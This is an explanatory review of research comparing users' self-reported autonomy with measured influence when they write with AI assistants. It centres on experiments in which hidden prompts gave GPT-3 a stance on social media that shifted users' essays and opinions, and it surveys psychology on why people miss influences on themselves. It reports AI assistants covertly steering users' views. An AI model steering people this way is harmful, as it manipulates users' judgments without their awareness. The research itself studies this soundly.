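# Self-reported autonomy and measured AI influence on people's judgments

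## Two ways to ask whether a person decided for themselves

Many people now write, plan and form opinions with help from AI systems that suggest words, arguments and options. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, have two main ways of asking whether these people still decide for themselves. They can ask the users, usually with a questionnaire after the task, and average the answers into a score for how free people felt. Or they can randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, then compare what the two groups write, choose or believe. Results from the two methods often seem to conflict.

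Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had each just written a short opinion piece on what social media does to society. While they typed, an AI assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured a randomly chosen side of the question, which the researchers disclosed only after the interview. One writer, P7, had the version that praised social media. P7 had already meant to write something favourable, accepted several suggestions, deleted the word "overall" from one of them and added a personal experience. When the interviewer asked whether the AI had influenced the writing, P7 thought it had not, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions."

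An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt such answers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had about a thousand people write with the same kind of assistant and a control group of 507 write without one. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant praised social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. If everyone with that assistant had given P7's answer, some of them would have been mistaken. The figures do not show that P7 was one of them, since P7 leaned toward the assistant's view from the start.

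### What an experiment measures

Let Y stand for whatever the researchers record about a person at the end: a survey answer, a choice, the share of an essay's sentences that take one side. Each person then has two possible values of Y, one for the case in which they use the AI and one for the case in which they do not. The AI's influence on that person is the difference between the two, and measured influence is the average of that difference over a group:

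*Measured influence = average of [ Y(with AI) − Y(without AI) ]*

Only one of the two values ever exists for any one person. P7 wrote with the assistant, so the essay P7 would have written alone that day does not exist. A second session without the assistant could not produce it, because P7 would already have read the suggestions.

Researchers can get around this problem by studying a group. The average of the individual differences equals the average of Y(with AI) minus the average of Y(without AI), so researchers can estimate each average from different people. If they assign the assistant at random, the two groups start out alike except for chance differences, which are small with several hundred people in each group. The control group's average can then stand in for what the other group's average would have been without the assistant.

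Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask participants what they had believed before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. The remembered opinions differed between the groups by 14% of their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Since participants were assigned to groups at random, their real prior opinions should have matched closely. The most likely explanation is that using the assistant changed what people remembered having thought, which makes recall a poor substitute for a control group.

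Different individual changes can also produce the same average. If ten people rate social media on a five-point scale and the assistant raises their average by 0.2 points, two people could have moved up a point while eight stayed put, or four could have moved up a point while two moved down a point and four stayed put. People do sometimes move away from the AI's position. P5 in the interviews, who disliked social media and had the favourable assistant, found that its suggestions made them want to argue the opposite. So a measured shift can show that people in a group moved, and by how much on balance, but not which people moved.

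What a study measures also depends on which groups it compares. A comparison between people with and without an AI measures the AI's whole effect, including that of interruptions and time spent reading suggestions. Comparing people whose AI argues for one side with people whose AI argues for the other holds those factors constant and isolates the effect of the stance. Jakesch and colleagues combined this counterbalanced design with a control group. They also recorded both the opinions in the essays and the answers to the later survey, since a hurried writer may let a suggested sentence stand without believing it.

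Influence, as the formula defines it, need not be harmful. Y also changes when a writer learns something true or meets a good argument for the first time. P16, another interviewee, would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, and described the suggestions as helpful. Jakesch and colleagues call social influence integral to human collaboration, although they also cite the classic experiments on conformity and obedience. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, a co-author of both writing studies, uses a harsher phrase, "the subtlest of manipulations". Some cases may be manipulation, but a difference between two averages cannot establish that. We would also need to know how the shift came about and whether the person would accept it on learning of it.

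### Reading the numbers

Questionnaires mostly use rating scales. The most common kind, the Likert scale, presents a statement and five or seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers number the options and usually average the answers to several related statements into one score.

Because scales differ in length and spread, a raw difference in scores means little by itself. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, judges labelled each sentence of the essays, which scored 1 if it called social media good, −1 if it called it bad and 0 otherwise. Each AI group averaged about 0.29 away from the control group, in the direction its assistant favoured. The standard deviation was 0.58, so d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5. By the usual convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large,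 though Jakesch and colleagues call their 0.5 large. Groups that differ by this much still overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from an AI group will be further toward the AI's side than a random person from the control group about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

Researchers often report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. It is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. Writers in the control group called social media good in 28% of their sentences, which gives odds of 0.28 / 0.72, or about 0.39. Jakesch and colleagues report that writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to do so. This figure comes from a logistic regression, which produces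 odds ratios, so it is most naturally read as one. On that reading, the odds rose to about 0.79, which corresponds to 44% of sentences. Doubling the percentage instead of the odds would give about 57%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, from 1.83 to 2.30, is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. A study with a dozen questionnaire items and several outcomes has many chances of producing a result by luck, and a public plan shows which comparison the researchers intended to make. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study of the same kind of influence, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Preregistration protects against picking results after the fact, but it doesn't correct a questionnaire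 that measures the wrong thing.

### Four questions that sound alike

People who have used an AI can report on at least four different things, and an answer about one is easily mistaken for an answer about another. The sample questions below come from the survey by Jakesch and colleagues and, for perceived autonomy, from *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested an interface for giving instructions to a robot.

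| Kind of report | What the person judges | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | How far they acted by their own choice | "The system helped me make my own decisions." (Schroder and colleagues) |
| Perceived influence | How much the AI affected their view or decision | Whether the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" (Jakesch and colleagues) |
| Awareness of bias | Whether the AI favoured one side | Whether the suggestions "were reasonable and balanced" (Jakesch and colleagues) |
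| General rating of the AI | Its usefulness, trustworthiness or appeal | "How useful was the writing assistant to you?" (Jakesch and colleagues) |

Only perceived influence concerns the quantity that an experiment estimates. A high autonomy rating does not contradict a measured shift, because a person can willingly adopt someone else's argument. In the interviews, P2 reported no pressure and spoke of having "my free will, I hope", but in the same answer said "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", and was fine with that. P7, by contrast, denied any influence, and an experiment can at least test such denials across a group.

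Noticing that an AI takes sides is also different from noticing its effect on oneself. Someone who has spotted a slant may even feel safer from its influence than they are. P5 saw early on how positive the suggestions were and resolved not to use them, but then wrote rebuttals to them, so the suggestions still influenced which points the essay covered.

People can also approve of AI help while objecting to some of its effects. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs on political topics with and without AI help, and had other people read them. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated when they used AI, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these changes but preferred the AI-assisted text even when made aware of the distortions, so a satisfaction rating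 alone would not have revealed their objections.

Two other instruments are similar to these four. In the writing study in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), participants rated how much they and the AI had each contributed to a text's ideas, organisation, phrasing and overall content. This is close to perceived influence, but it measures credit for the text and not influence on the writer's opinion. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measures how far users see an AI as sharing their values, which is related to the general rating but more specific. The alignment is called "perceived" because users can judge a system only by the behaviour they observe.

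Two of the items also combine separate judgments. In response to "inspired or changed", a person might gladly say they were inspired but deny that they were changed. With "reasonable and balanced", a respondent who finds an argument reasonable but one-sided cannot answer accurately. Agreement with that item is therefore weak evidence that someone missed the slant.

Researchers can ask every participant an opinion question, but only those who used an assistant can answer questions about what it did. Ratings of how much a system influenced people or supported their choices therefore usually lack a no-AI baseline. Comparing these ratings between two versions of a system can show which felt better to use, but not how either compares with working alone.

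### Where the autonomy questions come from

Most perceived-autonomy scales descend from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed as an account of motivation and wellbeing. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, describe autonomy as acting with willingness, endorsement or volition, in accordance with one's own goals and values. They warn against confusing it with independence or with being in control, since a person can willingly hand over control. A traveller who gladly lets a navigation app choose the route is autonomous in this sense.

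The theory came with questionnaires about life in general, and some are still used in research on AI. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of work overseeing systems, lists items on whether respondents feel "free to decide for myself how to live my life" and, scored in reverse, whether they feel pressured. To fit narrower settings, researchers often change a word or two. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) took a six-item classroom questionnaire about how much an instructor supports students' autonomy, replaced "instructor" with "tutor", and gave it to computer science students after sessions with human and AI tutors.

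Peters and colleagues tried to do this more systematically for technology. Their model, METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), separates several levels at which a product can satisfy or frustrate a need: the decision to adopt it, its interface, the tasks it enables, the wider behaviour it supports, and the user's life as a whole. The model also covers society, including people who never use the product. Peters and colleagues supplied new questionnaires for adoption, interface, task and life, and recommended adapting existing ones for behaviour. A product can satisfy a need at one level and frustrate it at another. For example, a casual game may satisfy a player's needs throughout play but crowd out things the player cares about more, leaving the player feeling less autonomous in life overall.

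Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction*, revised these scales in two preregistered studies, the larger with 1,221 users of Facebook, TikTok and two online learning platforms. They separated satisfaction from frustration, which the original versions had mixed. An interface item reads "I can customize [Facebook] to suit my needs", while in an item on life as a whole, users report whether the product "makes it harder to find time to pursue what matters to me". Scores on the scales correlated with users' satisfaction with the product and how usable they found it, which is useful to a designer who wants to know why people like a product. None of the published sample items is about whether the product has changed what the user thinks.

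The five-item scale in the SHRIMP study goes back to a 2001 study in which Kennon Sheldon and colleagues tested ten candidate psychological needs by asking what makes events satisfying. *Social, Spatial, and Self-Presence as Predictors of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction* (2026) also used items based on that study, asking users of social virtual reality to rate how free they felt "to do things my own way". In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted Sheldon's items to AI products. Their 328 participants watched videos of somebody else using eight invented AI applications and rated statements such as "The system let the users do things their own way." The fitness coach scored highest, at 3.88 out of 5, and the social media feed lowest, at 3.32. Sankaran and colleagues cautioned that longer, active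 use might show something different, which they called experienced autonomy.

Schroder and colleagues then put the statements into the first person. Their 35 participants told a two-armed robot in ordinary language to set a table, prepare a snack or clear up. Each person tried three versions of the interface. The plainest hid the robot's plan, and the fullest let users step through the plan and edit it in simulation before the robot moved. After each trial, participants rated the five statements, including "The system let me do things my own way" and "The system provided choices based on my true interests." The average rating was 3.15 with the plan hidden and 3.50 with full editing. Dividing that difference by the spread of the scores gives a d of roughly 0.4. This isn't comparable to the 0.5 from the writing experiment, which is in the same unit but measures a change in the opinions people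 wrote down, not in how they felt about an interface.

The scale suits a robot that sets tables, because the user already knows where the bowl should go and the only question is whether the robot lets them put it there. With an assistant that suggests opinions, what the user wants to say may itself change, and the five statements don't cover that. P2, whose essay had moved away from its neutral starting point, could sincerely agree with all five.

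The meaning of the scales has also shifted. Schroder and colleagues report their autonomy score as perceived control, which Peters and colleagues distinguish from autonomy. Participants in *AI Personalization Paradox* rated "I had full control over the writing content" as part of an autonomy score. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI job interviewers, uses its own items and treats a greater "sense of control" as greater autonomy. The traveller with the navigation app would score high on willingness and low on control, so the wording of the items can determine the result. Other researchers regard the instruments as unfinished. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) separates four dimensions of autonomy (making decisions, pursuing goals, controlling the system and acting responsibly toward others) and drafts a question for each, but leaves developing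 the measures to future work.

### One word, many meanings

This looseness is common across the field. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 that had "agency" or "autonomy" in their abstracts or keywords. Only 58 gave an explicit definition. In another 47, readers could infer a meaning from how the words were used, and in most of the rest the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. Authors often used the two words interchangeably. Self-determination theory was the most cited framework, but it appeared in only 17 papers.

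Bennett and colleagues found that the papers differed in four ways. They covered different timescales, from a button press to an evening of gaming to years of living with an illness. Some valued independence from other people, while others held that people exercise autonomy through their relationships. The other two differences directly affect what a questionnaire can detect.

One is the difference between material autonomy, meaning what a person can in fact do or bring about, and the experience of autonomy. Eighty papers dealt only with material autonomy, 46 only with the experience, and 33 with both. Two of the papers used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles before they could react for themselves. When the experimenters delayed the pulse slightly, but still delivered it before the person's own response, people felt more strongly that the action was theirs, even though they still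 played no part in causing it. This shows that a sense of agency can increase without any increase in agency, though it does not show that the same happens with judgments, such as opinions about social media.

The other difference is between causing an outcome and having it match one's values and goals. Nearly all the papers discussed causing an outcome, by carrying out an action (122 papers) or making a decision (99). Forty-one discussed whether outcomes matched the user's values and goals, which Bennett and colleagues call self-congruence. Only 24 considered how technology shapes those values and goals. A biased writing assistant raises this last issue, which is a problem for any questionnaire based on congruence. One autonomy item in *AI Personalization Paradox* reads "The writing outcome aligned with my intention and plan." A writer can sincerely agree with this even if the assistant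 supplied part of the intention.

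## Why people can miss an influence on their own judgment

A writer who adopts part of an assistant's opinion may sincerely call it their own because they cannot detect the influence. Wilson and Dunn (2004) argue in *Self-Knowledge* that people cannot observe much of their own mental processing through introspection, however much they want to. For example, joggers give higher estimates of a hill's steepness after a long run, yet they can still tilt a board by hand to match the slope. Psychologists disagree about how far this limit applies to opinions and choices. Most of their experiments did not involve AI, so the findings apply to AI users only by analogy.

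### Guessing at causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asking 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. Shoppers picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

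Nisbett and Wilson think that people who report the causes of their judgments usually haven't observed those causes. In their view, people instead use a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a judgment. Few people would think of position as a reason for liking stockings, so the shoppers ruled it out.

The same habit can also lead people to report an influence that wasn't there. In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Since they could only guess, the similar answers suggest that the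 readers were guessing too.

In a third study, students under-reported some influences on their answers and over-reported others. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name examples of categories such as detergents. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. For each answer, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many had been influenced. The result ranged from 0%, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported one as the researchers estimated had been influenced.

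People can also get cause and effect backwards. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed the same college instructor twice, once acting warm and once acting cold. Students who saw the warm version found his accent and mannerisms appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Yet the students who saw the cold version said that disliking these traits had lowered their opinion of him, and denied that their opinion of him had affected how they judged the traits.

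Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which limits how far the results generalise. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And they expect reports to be accurate when the influence is both noticeable and a plausible cause. An AI writing assistant could easily seem an implausible cause of a change in someone's opinions. Someone who thinks of it as a typing aid expects it to affect their spelling and speed, and may rely on that expectation when asked about their opinions.

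### Remembering an old opinion as the new one

Judging whether an assistant changed one's mind depends partly on memory, because it means comparing a present view with an earlier one. A 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman showed that people can get this comparison badly wrong. As Nisbett and Wilson describe it, high school students first gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the researchers put students who agreed about busing into groups of three and added a fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued hard for the other side.

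The planted student turned most of the students who had favoured busing against it, and made those who had opposed it much more moderate. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers, reminding them that the researchers had these on file and would check. A control group recalled its opinions accurately. The students who had favoured busing remembered opposing it, and more strongly than the original opponents did. No student said that the discussion had changed their position.

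Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a milder version of this with written arguments. At the start of a semester, they asked undergraduates how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited those with firm views on either side to take part. Six to eleven weeks later, the students read a randomly assigned text of about 1,900 words on the research, which either agreed or disagreed with their view. They then gave their current belief and tried to recall their original answer. The experiment had 128 participants, and a second one had 117. In the averages below, 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original view and 9 is the opposite extreme.

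| Experiment and text | Belief before | Belief after | Earlier belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, text disagreed | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 1, text agreed | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 2, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| 2, text agreed | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved by 1.79 points on average. By their own recollection, they had moved only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual change. The fraction was the same in the second experiment. Some of the error is ordinary forgetting, and some of the movement is the drift toward the middle that researchers should expect after selecting people with extreme scores. The students who read an agreeing text show roughly how large these effects are, since their recall was off by about 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 or more for the others.

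The students knew from the instructions that their text would present one side of the issue, but they still misjudged how far their views had shifted. Their scores on the comprehension tests had no clear relation to how accurately they recalled their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people rebuild an old belief from whatever is on their mind now, perhaps helped by an assumption that their views are stable. The distorted recall in the first co-writing experiment fits this account. Someone whose view changed a lot can therefore give a low answer to a question such as "how much did your view change?"

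### Taking ownership of words and choices

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported that people will defend a choice they did not make, an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred the rejected face, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

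Hall and colleagues later applied the same trick to politics. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they had voters fill in a survey on issues that divided the two main blocs, and secretly altered some answers to favour the other side. The voters missed most of the changes and argued for the altered positions. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that such false answers shifted people's real attitudes, and that part of the shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had to argue for the altered answer than among those who only confirmed it.

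These experimenters deceived participants about what the participants had said, which a writing assistant doesn't normally do. The closest parallel with an assistant is a writer who accepts a sentence it suggests and later has to explain the essay. A fluent explanation would not show that the idea began with the writer.

The larger effect of giving arguments fits an older idea, Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) summarises the theory as saying that people who lack access to an inner state have to infer it from external cues, such as their own behaviour. A person who has just written in favour of something, with nobody forcing them, may conclude that they favour it.

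Bem and Keith McConnell tested this in 1970 by having people write essays against their own views. In such experiments, writers who believe they had a free choice usually move toward the essay's position, while those who are ordered to write it or paid a lot for it do not. Bem and McConnell also asked participants what they had thought a week earlier, before writing the essay. Those who had shifted reported that their old opinion was the same as their new one. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the shift differently, as a way to relieve the discomfort of having done something unpleasant without a good reason. Both theories predict the shift without requiring the writer to notice it.

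The writers in these experiments whose views shift are those who believe they chose freely. The psychologist Harold Kelley observed that such experiments could not work if participants realised how much the experimenter was pressuring them, and Nisbett and Wilson agree. If AI suggestions work in a similar way, feeling autonomous could help to produce the influence, and the users who report the most autonomy could be among those whose views shift furthest. This is speculation, since none of these experimenters used an autonomy scale or an AI, but it is a reason not to assume that measured influence will fall as reported autonomy rises.

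Influence can also change people's behaviour without changing what they report. In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes heard what they took to be their own heartbeat. It sped up when they were about to receive an electric shock and stayed steady when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were unrelated to their hearts. But the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were.

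### Seeing it in other people

People often accept that an influence affects others but deny that it affected them. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson recount, participants took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as participants who could attribute these symptoms only to the shocks. Only three of the 12 people interviewed from the pill group said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, they typically replied that it was very interesting and probably true of many people, but not of them. Elliot Aronson, who ran some of the best-known dissonance experiments, told Nisbett and Wilson that his participants had said much the same.

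When Emily Pronin and colleagues described common biases to people, most rated themselves as less susceptible than the average person. The researchers named this the bias blind spot. Pronin argues that we judge other people's bias from what they do, but look for our own by introspection. If we aren't aware of a bias, introspection won't find it, and we take that as evidence that we are free of it.

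Any one of these people might be right, as with P7's denial in the writing interviews, but they cannot all be right. So when an AI user agrees that chatbots sway people, we still know little about whether they would recognise it in themselves.

### What a fair test of awareness requires

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed about 20 years of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. They think many researchers tested awareness badly and wrongly concluded that people were unaware of what influenced them. They set four criteria for an adequate test of awareness.

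| Criterion | What it requires | A test that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Pressures that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the report either | Experts rate how much each piece of information mattered only once, after hundreds of judgments, so one careless rating counts in full |
| Relevance | The question should concern the information that drove the behaviour | Interviewers ask shoppers about the position of the stockings, when the shoppers may have been comparing quality |
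| Immediacy | The report should come during the behaviour or straight after it | People learn to predict job performance from ability tests, make 40 more predictions without feedback, and only then rate each test's relevance |
| Sensitivity | The question should give memory the same cues as the original task | The same job study labels its ability tests A to F in three different tasks, which invites confusion between them |

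Better tests tend to find more awareness. In one experiment that Newell and Shanks favour, David Lagnado and colleagues asked people to rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each cue. The ratings closely followed the weights that the researchers calculated from the predictions, and giving them did not change how well people did the task. In another, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later they looked at 12 charts, each showing the weights behind one doctor's decisions, and picked the three most like their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance, so they clearly knew something about how they decided, though their knowledge was far from perfect.

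The objection to the stocking study goes back to a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. People tend to look along a row of goods from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair of stockings with the one before and prefers the later pair if it is no worse. If all the pairs are identical, the shopper will always choose the right-most one. A shopper who says "I chose on quality" is correct, because position only set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

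Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed one study, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their reasons. They recommended asking when people have such access rather than whether they have it at all.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, also defends introspection against the stocking study. It argues that the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding, and that researchers have wrongly tested it against the psychological causes of that process. It adds that researchers confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back on a decision.

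These arguments defend the shopper's self-knowledge more than the usefulness of the shopper's answer. If the interviewers had swapped the left-most and right-most pairs, many shoppers would have chosen a different pair. A shopper who denied this would have been mistaken, even with a perfect view of their own reasoning. Studies of AI influence measure this kind of difference. An assistant can bring to mind an argument that the writer finds convincing, and the argument then becomes the writer's honest reason for the opinion. Newell and Shanks discuss a similar case, in which a diner orders spinach because it is healthy and has forgotten that this belief came from her mother. They would not call the mother's advice an unconscious influence on the order, but an experiment that randomly assigned mothers' advice would still measure its effect.

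Some psychologists who replied to the 2014 review did not accept its conclusion. Some pointed out that researchers need a correct theory of what caused a behaviour before they can tell which questions to ask about it. They also argued that if people can report on only part of what their minds do, mismatches should appear even in a good test. Others cited strict experiments in which stimuli that people could not detect still affected simple decisions. Another reply questioned the standard used to conclude that people lack insight into their judgments. Its author applied the usual analysis to the judgments of a statistical model that used seven cues. The analysis detected only five, so an accurate report of all seven would have counted as poor insight.

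### Choices that people can explain

The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size or quality of the plot. Afterwards they reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices to estimate the weight each person had given each attribute, then correlated these estimates with the reported weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in step with the estimated ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

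The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies, and fewer in the film study, had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

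Morris and colleagues tested whether people who explain their choices accurately do so just by looking back over them, as an outsider could. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so they seem to have known something their behaviour did not reveal. This counts against the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson, that people explain themselves no better than a stranger could.

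Accuracy ranged from near perfect in some people to worse than chance in others. People's questionnaire ratings of their own self-insight did not predict their accuracy, so a user's confidence that they know their own mind is poor evidence that they do.

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) found weaker self-knowledge in a similar task. People chose 14 times among three hypothetical high schools that differed in graduation rates, test scores and other features, then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. The average correlation between the stated weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.52 in a general sample, 0.54 among parents of high-school-aged children, and slightly lower in two further studies. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.40 when people rated each feature's importance instead. Choosing by the stated weights would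 have led to a different school in 16% to 21% of cases.

Measurement error alone would keep these correlations below 1. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly by their stated weights, and got an average correlation of about 0.79 in most of the studies. Real people are less consistent than the simulated ones, so some of the remaining gap between their correlations and the simulated average may reflect inconsistent choices rather than a lack of insight.

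The two studies' correlations aren't directly comparable because they measure different kinds of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues tested whether people know which attributes mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to weigh it heavily did so more than other people. A person can rank their own priorities correctly without knowing how they compare with anyone else's. Morris and colleagues also estimated each person's weights from many more choices, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

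One result from the school studies is especially relevant to AI advice because it concerns reliance on someone else's verdict. In the last of these studies, about 800 people also saw, for every choice, an overall grade for each school from an invented rating website. The grade accounted for between 12% and 17% of the total weight in their choices, depending on the version of the task, while their own estimates ran from 6% to 12%. They underestimated its influence in every version. Their estimates were also below an equal share, which is 12.5% with eight attributes. People's tendency to exaggerate minor factors and play down major ones would not explain this, because it would pull estimates toward an equal share.

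### When to expect an accurate report

No single experiment has varied all the relevant conditions, so these predictions are inferred from comparing different experiments. Self-reports should be most accurate when the influence is an attribute the person can see and name, when it is a plausible reason for the choice, when the person chooses many times and can notice a pattern, and when they are asked soon afterwards. They should be least accurate after a single judgment that was influenced by how somebody framed the matter or by which considerations came up first. Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of attributes when nobody sets them out in a table, and they propose measuring accuracy in more realistic kinds of choice.

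On this reasoning, someone who compares twenty hotels with an AI's rating beside each should have a fair idea of whether the ratings influenced them, though the school studies suggest that they will underestimate how much. Someone who writes one essay with an assistant that keeps suggesting benefits and never costs should be much less able to tell. They have no series of choices to look back on, the assistant never showed them the missing arguments, and their memory of what they thought beforehand may already have changed.

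## Experiments on writing with a biased AI assistant

Research on biased writing assistants largely stems from a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Earlier work suggested that a biased assistant could skew the film and restaurant reviews people wrote with it. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's most capable language models, to test whether such an assistant could also change people's opinions on a public issue.

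### An assistant with a hidden stance

The 1,506 participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each saw a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They were randomly assigned to write alone (507 people), with an assistant that favoured social media (508) or with one that criticised it (491). Whenever someone with an assistant paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey text, letter by letter, to resemble a co-writer typing. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion or carry on typing.

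A model like GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so Jakesch and colleagues gave it a stance by adding text that the writer never saw. Their server preceded the essay with the discussion question and an instruction to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. This worked unless a writer argued firmly for the other side, in which case the suggestions began to support the writer's side instead. The researchers therefore added an instruction to write one more sentence on the chosen side, which they inserted just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. When the model finished a sentence that the writer had begun, only 62% of the completions supported that side, and another 19% presented social media as both good and bad.

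The researchers split the essays into 9,223 sentences and paid 500 other people to judge them. Each judge read 25 sentences and marked whether each argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

People who wrote alone leaned slightly against social media, calling it bad in 38% of their sentences. The critical assistant doubled the odds that a sentence would call it bad, and the favourable assistant doubled the odds that a sentence would praise it. Because the effect was about the same in both directions, it can't come from something that would push everyone the same way, such as a tendency for AI text to sound cheerful.

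After writing the essay, participants took a survey whose main question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The control group split almost evenly. The favourable assistant raised the share who called it good by ten percentage points and shifted answers overall by d = 0.22. The critical assistant shifted them the other way by d = 0.19. These effects are small, less than half the size of the effect on the essays. If opinions followed a bell curve, a random person from the favourable group would be more positive than a random person from the control group about 56 times in 100. People evidently did not adopt all the views they had let stand in their essays, even when surveyed a few minutes later.

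### Haste and the wish to please

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help and 25% with it, typically by starting a sentence and accepting the rest. They accepted 11.5% whole. About one person in four accepted nothing, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the assistant. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, though most did not.

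The effect on the essays was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds (0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.29 overall) and smaller among those who took four to six minutes (0.20). Haste therefore seems to explain part of the effect, but far from all of it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the assistant can change how long people take. Someone who accepts three long suggestions will finish quickly, with an essay full of the assistant's opinions.

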